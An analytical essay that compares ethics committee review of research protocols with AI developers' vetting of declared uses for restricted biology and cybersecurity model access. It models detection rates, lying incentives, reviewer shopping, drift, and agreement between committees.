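# What ethics review of research shows about approving AI uses in advance

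## How research ethics review works, and how AI developers review declared uses

A research ethics committee reads the written plan of a study, called the protocol, and decides whether the study may start. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in most other countries a research ethics committee; "ethics committee" here covers both. These committees have reviewed research on human participants for about half a century, based mostly on what researchers write about their own intentions.

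Some AI developers now do something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold some of their models' abilities from the general public, chiefly in biology and computer security, where the work is dual use, meaning that the same help could be used to design a vaccine or to poison someone. They release those abilities to vetted applicants through trusted access programmes. As part of the vetting, they read the applicant's declared use, which is the applicant's own account of what they will do with the model. A decision to grant access on that basis is a use-case approval. The practice has precedents. OpenAI once reviewed products built on its GPT-3 model before they launched, and data access committees judge the stated purposes of scientists who want sensitive datasets.

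Whether a reviewer can detect a dangerous use by reading the declared one depends largely on who wrote it. An unwitting applicant truthfully describes a risky plan without seeing the risk, but an expert reviewer may well see it. A drifting applicant declares a true purpose and later does something else, so there is nothing to find at the time of the decision. A deceptive applicant knowingly writes a false or misleading declaration to get approval. Ethics committees have decades of experience with applicants, and researchers have studied how the committees performed. How much of that experience applies to AI depends first on how similar the two review procedures are.

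### A protocol before a US ethics committee

The American system arose after the Tuskegee syphilis study. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men and did not offer penicillin to those who had syphilis, although it was the standard treatment by 1943. This continued until a press report in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. From then on, institutions that wanted federal health funding for research on people had to set up a board to review that research, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

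The main regulation today is the Common Rule, so called because many federal departments share its text. It applies when those departments conduct or support research on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for committees that review trials of drugs and medical devices.

Suppose a psychologist wants to pay forty adults to sleep four hours a night for a week and then test them in a driving simulator. She submits a protocol that sets out whom she will recruit, what they will undergo, what could go wrong and how she will store the data. She also submits the advertisement for volunteers and the consent form.

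The committee's office first decides how much review the study needs. Some research is exempt. An anonymous online survey about sleep habits, for example, would normally need no committee approval, and a staff member often makes that determination. Expedited review is for certain kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to studies already approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines minimal risk as expected harm or discomfort no greater than people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If the psychologist only wanted to record her volunteers' usual nights with sensors on the skin, the committee's chair or one experienced member could approve the study alone. That reviewer could also ask for changes, but only the full committee can reject a protocol.

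Sleeping four hours a night for a week probably exceeds minimal risk, so the committee reviews this protocol at a meeting. The committee must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including one whose main concerns are outside science, and approval requires a majority of those present. A member with a conflicting interest in the study can answer questions about it but can't take part in the decision.

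Section 46.111 of the regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) lists the criteria for approval, starting with risk. The researcher must minimise risks to participants through sound design that exposes nobody to unnecessary risk and, where appropriate, by using procedures participants already undergo for diagnosis or treatment. Any remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to any benefits participants can expect and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. For the sleep study, a committee might ask whether five hours a night would answer the question as well as four, and whether anyone will drive home afterwards. The other criteria are fair selection of participants, informed consent and a record of it, monitoring of the data for safety where needed, and protection of privacy. People vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need additional safeguards.

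The risk criterion also contains an exclusion that is important for dual use. Committees "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research when they count its risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, but the wording is general. An interrogator might find the sleep study useful, since it would show how quickly judgement fails in a tired person, but under the Common Rule the committee should not count that possibility as a risk. The Justice Department's version of the rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), has the same exclusion.

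The committee can approve the protocol, require modifications or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. In the sleep study, it might withhold approval until the psychologist adds taxis home, names a physician and sets a threshold for calling the physician when a volunteer is struggling. She revises the protocol, the committee approves it, and the study begins.

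Approval covers only the protocol as written. If she later wants to try three hours a night, she must submit an amendment and have it approved first, unless participants face an immediate hazard. Studies that went to a full meeting normally need continuing review at least once a year while participants are still taking part. Since the revised Common Rule took effect in 2019, most studies that qualified for expedited review no longer need continuing review. Researchers must also report unexpected problems that put people at risk. A committee can suspend or end its approval if a researcher doesn't follow its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

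At nearly all of these steps, the committee works from documents that the researcher wrote. Federal oversight of the committees is thin. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research with federal health funding, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. If inspections were spread evenly, each board would be inspected roughly every seventeen years. Inspectors mainly check whether boards follow the regulations. As of January 2023, neither agency had assessed how well the reviews protect people, in part because no validated measure existed. The United States therefore has no official count of the dangerous protocols that boards have caught or missed.

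### An application to OpenAI's biology programme

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a protocol is an intake form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. As of September 2026, organisations use it to request access to the company's mainline models for life sciences work. An applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research purpose must be consistent with the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for further documents or clarification before approval and at any time afterwards.

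Reviewers need little knowledge of biology to apply the mission test. A vaccine company that wants help with antigen design passes easily, while an advertising agency that wants help with virology does not. The test is weak against a person with bad intentions inside a suitable institution, and several of the other terms address that case by giving the customer some of the responsibility for monitoring. Customers declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees use of the programme. They must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

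The clause headed "Approved Use Cases" allows the customer to use the programme only for legitimate, beneficial and institutionally authorised biology research described in its approved application. It lists what such research may include, such as biomedical research, vaccine and drug development, genomics, computational biology, laboratory support and supervised teaching. Nearly any life scientist's work could fit this list, so the real limit is the applicant's description of the research, and that limit will be vague if a vague description is approved.

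The customer also warrants that everything in the form is true, and must tell OpenAI in writing about material changes. A false or misleading statement is a material breach of the contract, as is failing to report that something in the form has changed. In either case, OpenAI can suspend or terminate access without a refund, add conditions or go to court. The customer must also cover third parties' losses from any use that violates the terms. Such penalties work best on an established company with assets and a reputation. They have much less effect on someone who needs the model only once, and none until somebody discovers the breach.

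OpenAI has a separate access process for its most capable biology models, and it relies more on approving users in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, a safety document from June 2026, describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, with controlled access as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help to make a biological weapon, but OpenAI did not give it the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Before granting access, staff consider whether the applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use case, suitable governance and the means to control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening.

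OpenAI has since divided the Rosalind programme into tiers. According to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, applicants describe their research and intended use, and the company decides which tier they qualify for. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and comes with stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires an additional review. Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff. OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions with service agreements more detailed answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI again considers the intended use, along with biosafety and security controls, and still blocks content associated with weapons.

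### Two programmes for computer security

Anthropic's Claude models have automated safeguards that block some cybersecurity work, and professionals who do this work can apply to have the safeguards adjusted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three tiers on October 6, 2026.

Defense Access suits people who analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins or check whether a reported weakness is real, and it is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access, which allows up to 75 users, is for organisations that do penetration testing (attacking systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) and for those that write the tools to do it. Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 users, is for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. All tiers prohibit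 certain activities, including mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic's general rules, the *Usage Policy*, still apply to everyone in the programme.

Every applicant describes what their team does and how they will use Claude. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. The application for Defense Access consists of that description, the identity check, acceptance of the terms and a statement about login security. The target for a decision is two days.

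Applicants for the higher tiers must provide evidence that others can verify. A company's own red team must show that the company has a security programme, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. An established testing firm can instead present an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic asks for links to registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The target for a Red Team decision is two weeks, though high demand has slowed these reviews. Specialized Access reviews have no set target and take even longer.

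This is sensible, but the evidence mostly concerns competence and standing. An accreditation makes it more likely that a firm does what it claims to do, but is little help in predicting what one of its employees will type next month. Specialized Access has the requirement closest to a protocol. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems in question and must detail the activities they can't accomplish in the Red Team tier, much as an ethics committee asks whether a less risky design would be enough. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government.

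Approval covers internal use: work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting within a programme's rules. Serving customers requires a separate application for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and the customer sees only finished work. It also accepts them for some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor read its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the greatest risk lies in direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch has far less opportunity to do so. These restrictions on end users reduce how much Anthropic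 has to rely on the declared use.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default the programme requires human review of automated safety flags. However, organisations that already hold a data retention exemption for certain Claude models can use the programme internally with no retention. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may remove members that serve customers without approval.

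Refused applicants can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave reasons why an organisation might fail. Some concern the applicant's work and whether Anthropic can verify it. Others concern diversion, and even an entirely honest declared use would not settle them. They are the legal environment in which the organisation operates, the chance that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

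As of November 2026, OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, had a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier, normally for organisations, that added authorised attacks and specialised cyber models. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and the work they want to support, and it weighs the intended use together with identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not give their customers access. Approval does not include zero data retention.

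In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI writes that the identification and use-case information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and that these measures reduce risk in combination with its other safeguards. It is fairer to test this claim against the record of ethics committees than the stronger claim that review catches dangerous uses.

### The two systems side by side

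The table sets the stages of committee review against the two AI schemes that resemble it most closely.

| Part of the process | US ethics committee | OpenAI, biology access | Anthropic, cyber access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | Protocol, consent form and recruitment material for one study | Intake form on the organisation and its research purpose | Description of the team's work and its use of Claude; identity details; evidence by tier |
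| Who decides | A committee with at least one outside member | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier |
| Sorting by risk | Exempt, expedited or full review | One form for mainline models, another route for GPT-Rosalind | Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access |
| Main test | Risks to participants are minimal for the design and reasonable against the benefits; consent is adequate | The purpose is legitimate and fits the institution's mission | Identity, type of work and security controls fit the tier |
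| Change of plan | Amendment, with approval before the change | Written notice of material changes | New application for a higher tier or a service to customers |
| After approval | Continuing review of riskier studies; reports of problems | Notice of misuse within 24 hours; further documents on request | Data retention, with exemptions; human review of safety flags |
| Sanction | Suspension or end of approval | Suspension or termination; legal remedies | Narrower access or none |

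The parts of the two systems correspond quite well, but the systems guard against different harms. An ethics committee protects the people who take part in a study, while an AI developer worries mainly about people with no connection to the applicant who might later be hurt by a weapon or an intrusion. Those later harms are close to the ones the Common Rule leaves out of a committee's assessment. Some dangerous work never reaches a committee because it involves no human subject, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or samples. An experiment on a virus that involves no such person falls outside the rule, however dangerous the virus is.

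This affects how to read the evidence on committees. An ethics committee that approved a study whose results later helped a poisoner may have followed its instructions exactly, so the case would be little evidence of whether its members could have spotted the danger if asked to look for it. Similarly, success at protecting participants is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing misuse. Findings about how people review plans in general should transfer better to the review of AI uses: whether different reviewers reach the same decision, whether false statements get through, and whether people afterwards do what they described.

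AI reviewers also approve something broader than ethics committees do. The sleep study has one design, with a fixed number of volunteers and hours, and a reviewer can check it line by line for harm. Access to a model covers many tasks, most of which the applicant has not thought of yet. A reviewer who approves a field of work, such as "vaccine development" or "penetration testing", is approving a kind of user more than a plan. This may be why the AI schemes put so much effort into identity, credentials and security controls. Ethics committees have usually needed these less, because most are in universities and have traditionally reviewed their own institution's researchers.

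AI developers also have a commercial interest in whether a use is approved, since they sell the product they are granting access to. Ethics committees can have a commercial interest too. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, reviewed 25 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO. Some policymakers have asked whether the profit motive leads certain boards to put volume ahead of care.

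Once the work begins, developers are clearly better placed than ethics committees to monitor it. The Common Rule gives a committee the authority to observe a study, or to have someone else do so, but committees rarely observe research and mostly rely on the researcher's reports. A model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and the developer can often log what users ask of it. In the Rosalind programme, OpenAI looks for use that is materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose, drawing on automated classifiers, account indicators and, where available, specialist review. This gives it some chance of noticing when a customer drifts from the approved purpose, which no one could have predicted from the application. However, some customers keep no logs that the developer can read, and logs record only what passes through the model. The developer cannot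 see what a user then does with an answer in the laboratory, whereas the university can at least go in.

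## Theory: what a declared use can reveal

Most people who apply for access to a restricted AI model are presumably benign, meaning they describe a harmless use and then keep to it. The only mistake a reviewer can make with them is to refuse access. The danger comes from unwitting, drifting and deceptive applicants.

An unwitting applicant might be a laboratory director who wants a model to predict which mutations let a virus escape antibodies. She is thinking about vaccines and describes the work accurately, but a virologist could tell from her form that the same predictions would help someone design a more dangerous virus.

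An applicant may drift from the use he declared. For example, a security tester might declare that he will test his clients' networks, do so for four months, then lose a contract and break into the former client's systems. He meant what he said when he applied, which *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?*, a psychology paper on lies about the future, calls a true intention. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore have passed him.

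A deceptive applicant might copy the vaccine laboratory's description, and the reviewer would then have to tell apart two applicants with identical descriptions.

### How many dangerous applicants review stops

Take only the applicants who already have a dangerous use in mind when they apply, whether or not they see the danger. Let h be the share of them who declare that use truthfully, s the rate at which reviewers detect the danger in a true declaration, and r the rate at which they detect a false one. The share of dangerous applicants that review stops is then

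hs + (1 − h)r

The first term covers mostly unwitting applicants, since few people who know their plan is dangerous would write it down, and the second covers deceptive ones. The formula leaves out drifting applicants because reviewers refuse them only as often as they mistakenly refuse benign applicants.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values for any AI programme. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are dangerous. One in five dangerous applicants declares the intended use truthfully (h = 0.2). Reviewers catch 90% of the truthful ones (s = 0.9) and 10% of those who lie (r = 0.1), and they refuse 5% of benign applicants. The share of dangerous applicants stopped is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. Review stops 2.6 dangerous applicants on average and refuses about 500 benign ones, or about 192 for each dangerous applicant stopped.

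Better experts would barely help here, since raising s to 1 lifts the average catch only from 2.6 to 2.8. An extra percentage point on h or r raises the catch four times as much as an extra point on s. The table shows how many of the 10 dangerous applicants the review stops at other values, with s still at 0.9.

| | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
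| r = 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| r = 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Review works well when most dangerous applicants are well-meaning scientists, even if reviewers can't spot a lie. If most of them are planning to hurt someone, its success depends almost entirely on r. Developers can try to improve r, but h depends mostly on who applies. Counting every dangerous applicant equally probably also overstates how much review helps, because the people it misses are disproportionately those who intend harm.

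Whether catching 2.6 in 10 dangerous users is good depends on the alternative. Compared with opening the model to everyone, review keeps out about a quarter of the dangerous users. But it also lets in 7.4 who would have no access if the model were withheld from everyone, so the benefits to some 9,500 benign users have to outweigh the harm those 7.4 might do.

The false alarms occur because dangerous applicants are so rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for security screening, used the same proportions, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. A threshold that caught 8 of the 10 spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, while one that flagged only 39 loyal employees would miss 8 of the spies. The council advised agencies that use the polygraph at all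 to treat a failed test only as a trigger for closer investigation. Access reviewers could similarly telephone applicants who look suspicious, including the 500 benign ones, before refusing any of them. Fewer honest people would be refused, but reviewers would not call the 7.4 dangerous applicants who had passed.

How high r could be depends on how well reviewers can detect lies. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 computer models that classify statements as truthful or deceptive. Average accuracy was 74.4% where half the statements were lies, and large language models had not improved on older methods. People, including professionals, often do no better than chance. A reviewer at chance refuses liars as often as honest applicants, so r would be 0.05 in the example. A detector with 74.4%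 accuracy, set to refuse only 5% of honest applicants, would catch about 37% of liars, assuming that its scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width. Review would then stop 4.8 of the 10.

Even 37% is probably too high for declared uses. About two fifths of the reports that Loconte and colleagues covered were about fake product or service reviews, and accuracy fell by about five points when researchers tested a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Lies about plans may also be harder to spot than lies about the past. According to *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, people imagine future events in less detail than past ones, so a truthful plan has less detail to set it apart from an invented one. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models tend to treat factual plausibility as a sign of honesty. A deceptive applicant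 with scientific training can easily sound plausible, and may describe a project that his laboratory really runs.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

More skilled reviewers would not be enough to fix the problem with r. Economists call statements cheap talk when they are free to make, bind nobody and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain its limits with a job applicant called Sally. In their first example, Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she had high ability, so the company can ask about her ability and believe her answer. In the second, she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She would then claim high ability in either case, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

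A deceptive applicant's application resembles the second example. Someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a weapon both want approval, so both will write "vaccine". An unwitting applicant's application is closer to the first example. She doesn't want to cause an outbreak, so she has less reason to hide the details that would let an expert warn her, though she also wants approval and may leave out something awkward. This difference in incentives is why the same reviewer can have a high s and a low r.

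*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between. In its model, a sender knows where the truth lies on a scale, such as how safe a project is, and a receiver acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

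In a standard version of the model, safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the one it prefers, and the applicant wants the reviewer to treat the project as safer than it is by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the applicant can credibly convey only whether the project's safety is above or below 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, the applicant can't credibly convey anything. A reviewer can therefore still learn something from a scientist who exaggerates moderately, but not from someone with a strong interest in deceiving the reviewer.

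Farrell and Rabin add a condition for statements about what the speaker plans to do. Such a statement is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. If a woman who wants company tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, her statement is self-committing because the friend will now be there. A declared use is not self-committing, because approval gives the applicant access to the model but no new reason to keep to the plan, so the declaration alone does nothing to prevent drift.

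Credentials can reveal things about applicants that their words can't. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that an alterable characteristic such as education distinguishes good applicants from bad only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some level and 1 to everybody else. Reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1, which is less than the first group's cost if the level is above 1 and more than the second group's cost if it is below 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

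An accreditation in security testing works in this way against outsiders. A real testing firm acquires one in the ordinary course of business, while an impostor would have to build something like a real firm. The accreditation does not separate an honest employee of the firm from a dishonest one, because both can use it equally easily. Signals can also leave honest applicants worse off. If Spence's two groups are equal in size, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. In AI access, a three-person laboratory that does honest work but has no compliance office would lose out in the same way.

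A declaration can itself become a costly signal if the expected penalty for lying is large enough. Suppose a false declaration is worth G to a liar, who thinks the developer will discover it with probability q and then impose a penalty F. Ignoring the effort of forging evidence and any dislike of lying, he will refrain only if qF is greater than G. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

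*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) examines what happens when a sender can lie to a receiver but suffers a penalty for it. Nearly every sender exaggerates, and those near the top of the scale all end up making the same claims. Even honest-minded senders exaggerate, because the receiver already discounts what she hears and would take a modest claim to mean that the truth is lower still. Claims approach the truth as the penalty becomes very large, and lose their meaning as it falls towards zero.

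Checking works better than penalties when there is a fact to check. A reviewer who contacts the certification body can catch a false claim of accreditation, however much the applicant stood to gain by lying. But reviewers can check only present facts, such as an applicant's employer, a certificate or permission from the owner of the systems under test. They can't check what the applicant will do after approval.

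### Several reviewers and several attempts

Applicants who are refused can try another reviewer. If each reviewer independently approves a bad plan with probability p, the chance that at least one of k reviewers approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a 2009 undercover test, a third of the boards approved a fictitious study. At that rate, a bad plan sent to three reviewers has about a 70% chance of being approved by at least one.

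Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the same formula for groups in which any one member can act alone. In their model, everybody wants what is best for all but judges a project's value with some random error. One member's approval is enough for the project to go ahead, so the most optimistic member decides and bad projects go ahead too often. This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, in which the majority of a group of independent, better-than-chance judges becomes more reliable as the group grows. The paper's remedies include a stricter threshold for each member. Requiring every reviewer to approve would be another way to stop shopping. It would let through only 1 in 27 of the bad plans above, about 4%, but it would also block more good ones. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good plans, three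 reviewers with a veto would refuse 14%.

In the earlier example, shopping mainly helps applicants who declare truthfully. Their chance of approval rises from 10% with one reviewer to 27% with three, so shopping weakens the part of review that was working. Deceptive applicants gain little, since 90% of them pass the first reviewer. An unwitting applicant may also learn from the first refusal what was wrong. If she then leaves out that detail when she applies elsewhere, she becomes a deceptive applicant who knows more than most about what to hide.

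All this assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If all reviewers instead approved the same third of bad plans and refused the rest, a bad plan would have a 33% chance of approval whether it was submitted once or three times. But requiring three approvals would also let through 33% of bad plans, compared with 4% if errors were independent. Correlated errors therefore protect against shopping but make panels nearly useless. Ethics committees disagree about the same proposal too often for their errors to be perfectly correlated, but panels of AI reviewers may be closer to perfect correlation.

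Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A panel of k judges with correlated errors is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2, and adding similar models could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study tested the review of applications, where the exact correlation may differ. Still, approval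 by several models should give a developer little assurance that a declaration is true.

The shopping formula describes an opportunity that applicants may seldom take. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported a few cases of researchers who disliked one board's review and moved to another board without telling it about the first. The FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews and received 55 comments, most from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of such shopping. It dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping either did not occur or was too small a problem to need a rule. This is some evidence that shopping was rare among researchers, but it is weaker than it looks, because a board that isn't told about an earlier refusal has no first-hand knowledge to report.

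### Drift after approval

Small monthly rates of drift add up. If 2% of the users still keeping to their declared use depart from it each month, about 22% will have drifted after one year (1 − 0.98^12) and 38% after two.

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to drift. If instead a tenth of users drift at 20% a month and the rest never do, the average rate at the start is again 2%, but only 9% have drifted after a year, because most of the users prone to drift do so early. Most departures would also be harmless, such as a vaccine group starting a project on diagnostics. Still, an approval becomes a less accurate description of its holder over time. At the 2% rate, a check every three months that found every departure would limit the share drifting undetected to about 6%. Reading the original application more carefully would not change any of these figures.

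### What declarations do when they don't detect

A defender of use-case approval can accept all of this and reply that detection was never the main purpose. Declarations may also deter dangerous people from applying, make liars liable, prompt applicants to think about risks and give auditors something to compare with later conduct. These effects could easily be larger than the effect of detection. If having to declare a use deterred 5 of the 10 dangerous applicants, and review stopped 26% of the rest, the two together would stop an average of 6.3, compared with 2.6 for review alone.

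Research on lie detection gives some support to the idea that screening deters misuse. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably discourages some security violations and some applications from risky people, because people believe in the test, sometimes more than its accuracy justifies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) asserts that verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records together deter misuse of large-scale computing power. The declared purpose is probably the weakest of the three, since an applicant can invent a purpose more easily than an identity or a record. Deterrence that depends on belief also fades as people learn how often false applications succeed, and the most determined are likely to find out first. The council also warned that overconfidence in a screening test leads officials to relax other security measures.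 A developer that removes a model's refusals for approved users runs the same risk.

Liability works through the penalty F, which can apply only if a statement is definite enough to be false. "We will use the model for biology research" is too vague to make anyone liable. Reviewers can sensibly insist on particulars and treat vagueness as a bad sign, but a practised liar can supply particulars too. An audience beyond the reviewer may help. Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second listener can either discipline a speaker or subvert communication with the first. A biosafety officer who received a copy of the declaration would notice if the project did not exist, but an honest company would become vague if competitors could read it. No feasible penalty deters a person who expects to die in the attack or to be beyond the reach of the courts.

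Having to declare a use could plausibly make unwitting applicants think about how their work might be misused. The theory of cheap talk doesn't support this claim, because its models assume the sender already knows the truth. The effect probably depends heavily on the questions. If the laboratory director is asked what the work is for, she may simply write about vaccines, but if she is asked how a stranger could misuse the results, she might see the problem before any reviewer does. An experiment could test this by giving applicants different forms and counting how many change their plans.

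The value of a baseline for audit is the most convincing of the four, because it addresses drift, which review at the start can't. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes combining authorised access for security researchers with extra logging and monitoring, which could also expose a thief using a researcher's credentials. The baseline helps only when the forbidden conduct looks different from the declared conduct. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build usage rules into AI chips, concedes that a chip used to search for software vulnerabilities cannot reveal whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A log of requests to a model has the same limit if the declared use was "vulnerability research". If the security tester had instead listed the systems he was allowed to test, his first request about the former client's network after the contract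 ended would have stood out.

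## Controlled comparisons: different committees judging the same proposal

The share of dangerous applicants that review stops depends partly on s, the rate at which reviewers detect the danger in a truthful application. This rate is hard to measure for ethics committees because nobody keeps a list of the dangerous plans they should have caught. Researchers have more often measured whether committees that read the same proposal make the same decision. If committees disagree, approval depends partly on which one gets the application, and a refused applicant has good reason to try another.

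*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered nearly 200 papers on ethics review, 61 of which examined variation between committees. In much of the literature on variation, researchers describe their own attempts to get approval, often for one study at several sites. Comparisons are more informative when someone deliberately gives several reviewers the same material, or changes only one feature of it.

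### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of proposals on which two committees agree, but it can be high for uninteresting reasons. Two committees that each approve 95% of applications at random will agree on about 90% of them without reading a word. Kappa is a measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

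It equals 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

In *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, Cicchetti (1993) gives an example from a psychology journal where two people independently reviewed each of 996 manuscripts.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 181 | 172 | 353 |
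| First reviewer rejects | 173 | 470 | 643 |
| Total | 354 | 642 | 996 |

The reviewers agreed on 181 + 470 = 651 manuscripts, or 65.4%. Each accepted about 35% of manuscripts. If their judgements were independent, both would have accepted 12.6% and both would have rejected 41.6%, for a chance agreement of 54.2%. Their actual agreement was 11.2 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 45.8, which gives a kappa of 0.24.

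Kappa is unstable when one of the decisions is rare. Suppose two committees each refuse 5 of the same 100 applications. If they have one refusal in common, they agree on 92 applications and kappa is 0.16. If they have three in common, they agree on 96 and kappa is 0.58. Dangerous applications to an AI developer are probably much rarer than 5 in 100, so a useful comparison of access reviewers would need to include many applications that reviewers should refuse.

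### How often committees make the same decision

The least reassuring result comes from animal research. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) recruited a random sample of 50 US committees that approve animal experiments. Each committee supplied the last three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed each one again. The reviewers could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until they had more information, or reject it. Across the 150 protocols, the two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

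Agreement between committees was no better than chance, however severe the procedures were, according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a report on the study in the journal *Animal Welfare*.

The second committees also tended to be stricter than the first, perhaps because the researchers waiting to start work were not their colleagues. This explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. The protocols themselves were probably another cause. Reviewers judged 61% of them to be hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Two committees that have to guess what a researcher means can easily guess differently. Forms for AI access are often much shorter than a protocol, so their reviewers may have to guess more.

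Committees were somewhat more consistent in a British comparison. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues followed the three committees of one English health region from February 2004 to February 2005. For each of 18 real applications, one committee reviewed it as usual and sent the researcher its decision. The other two reviewed the same application as a dummy, mixed in with their ordinary business and not labelled as a dummy. All three committees made the same decision on 11 applications. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73, so the study is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

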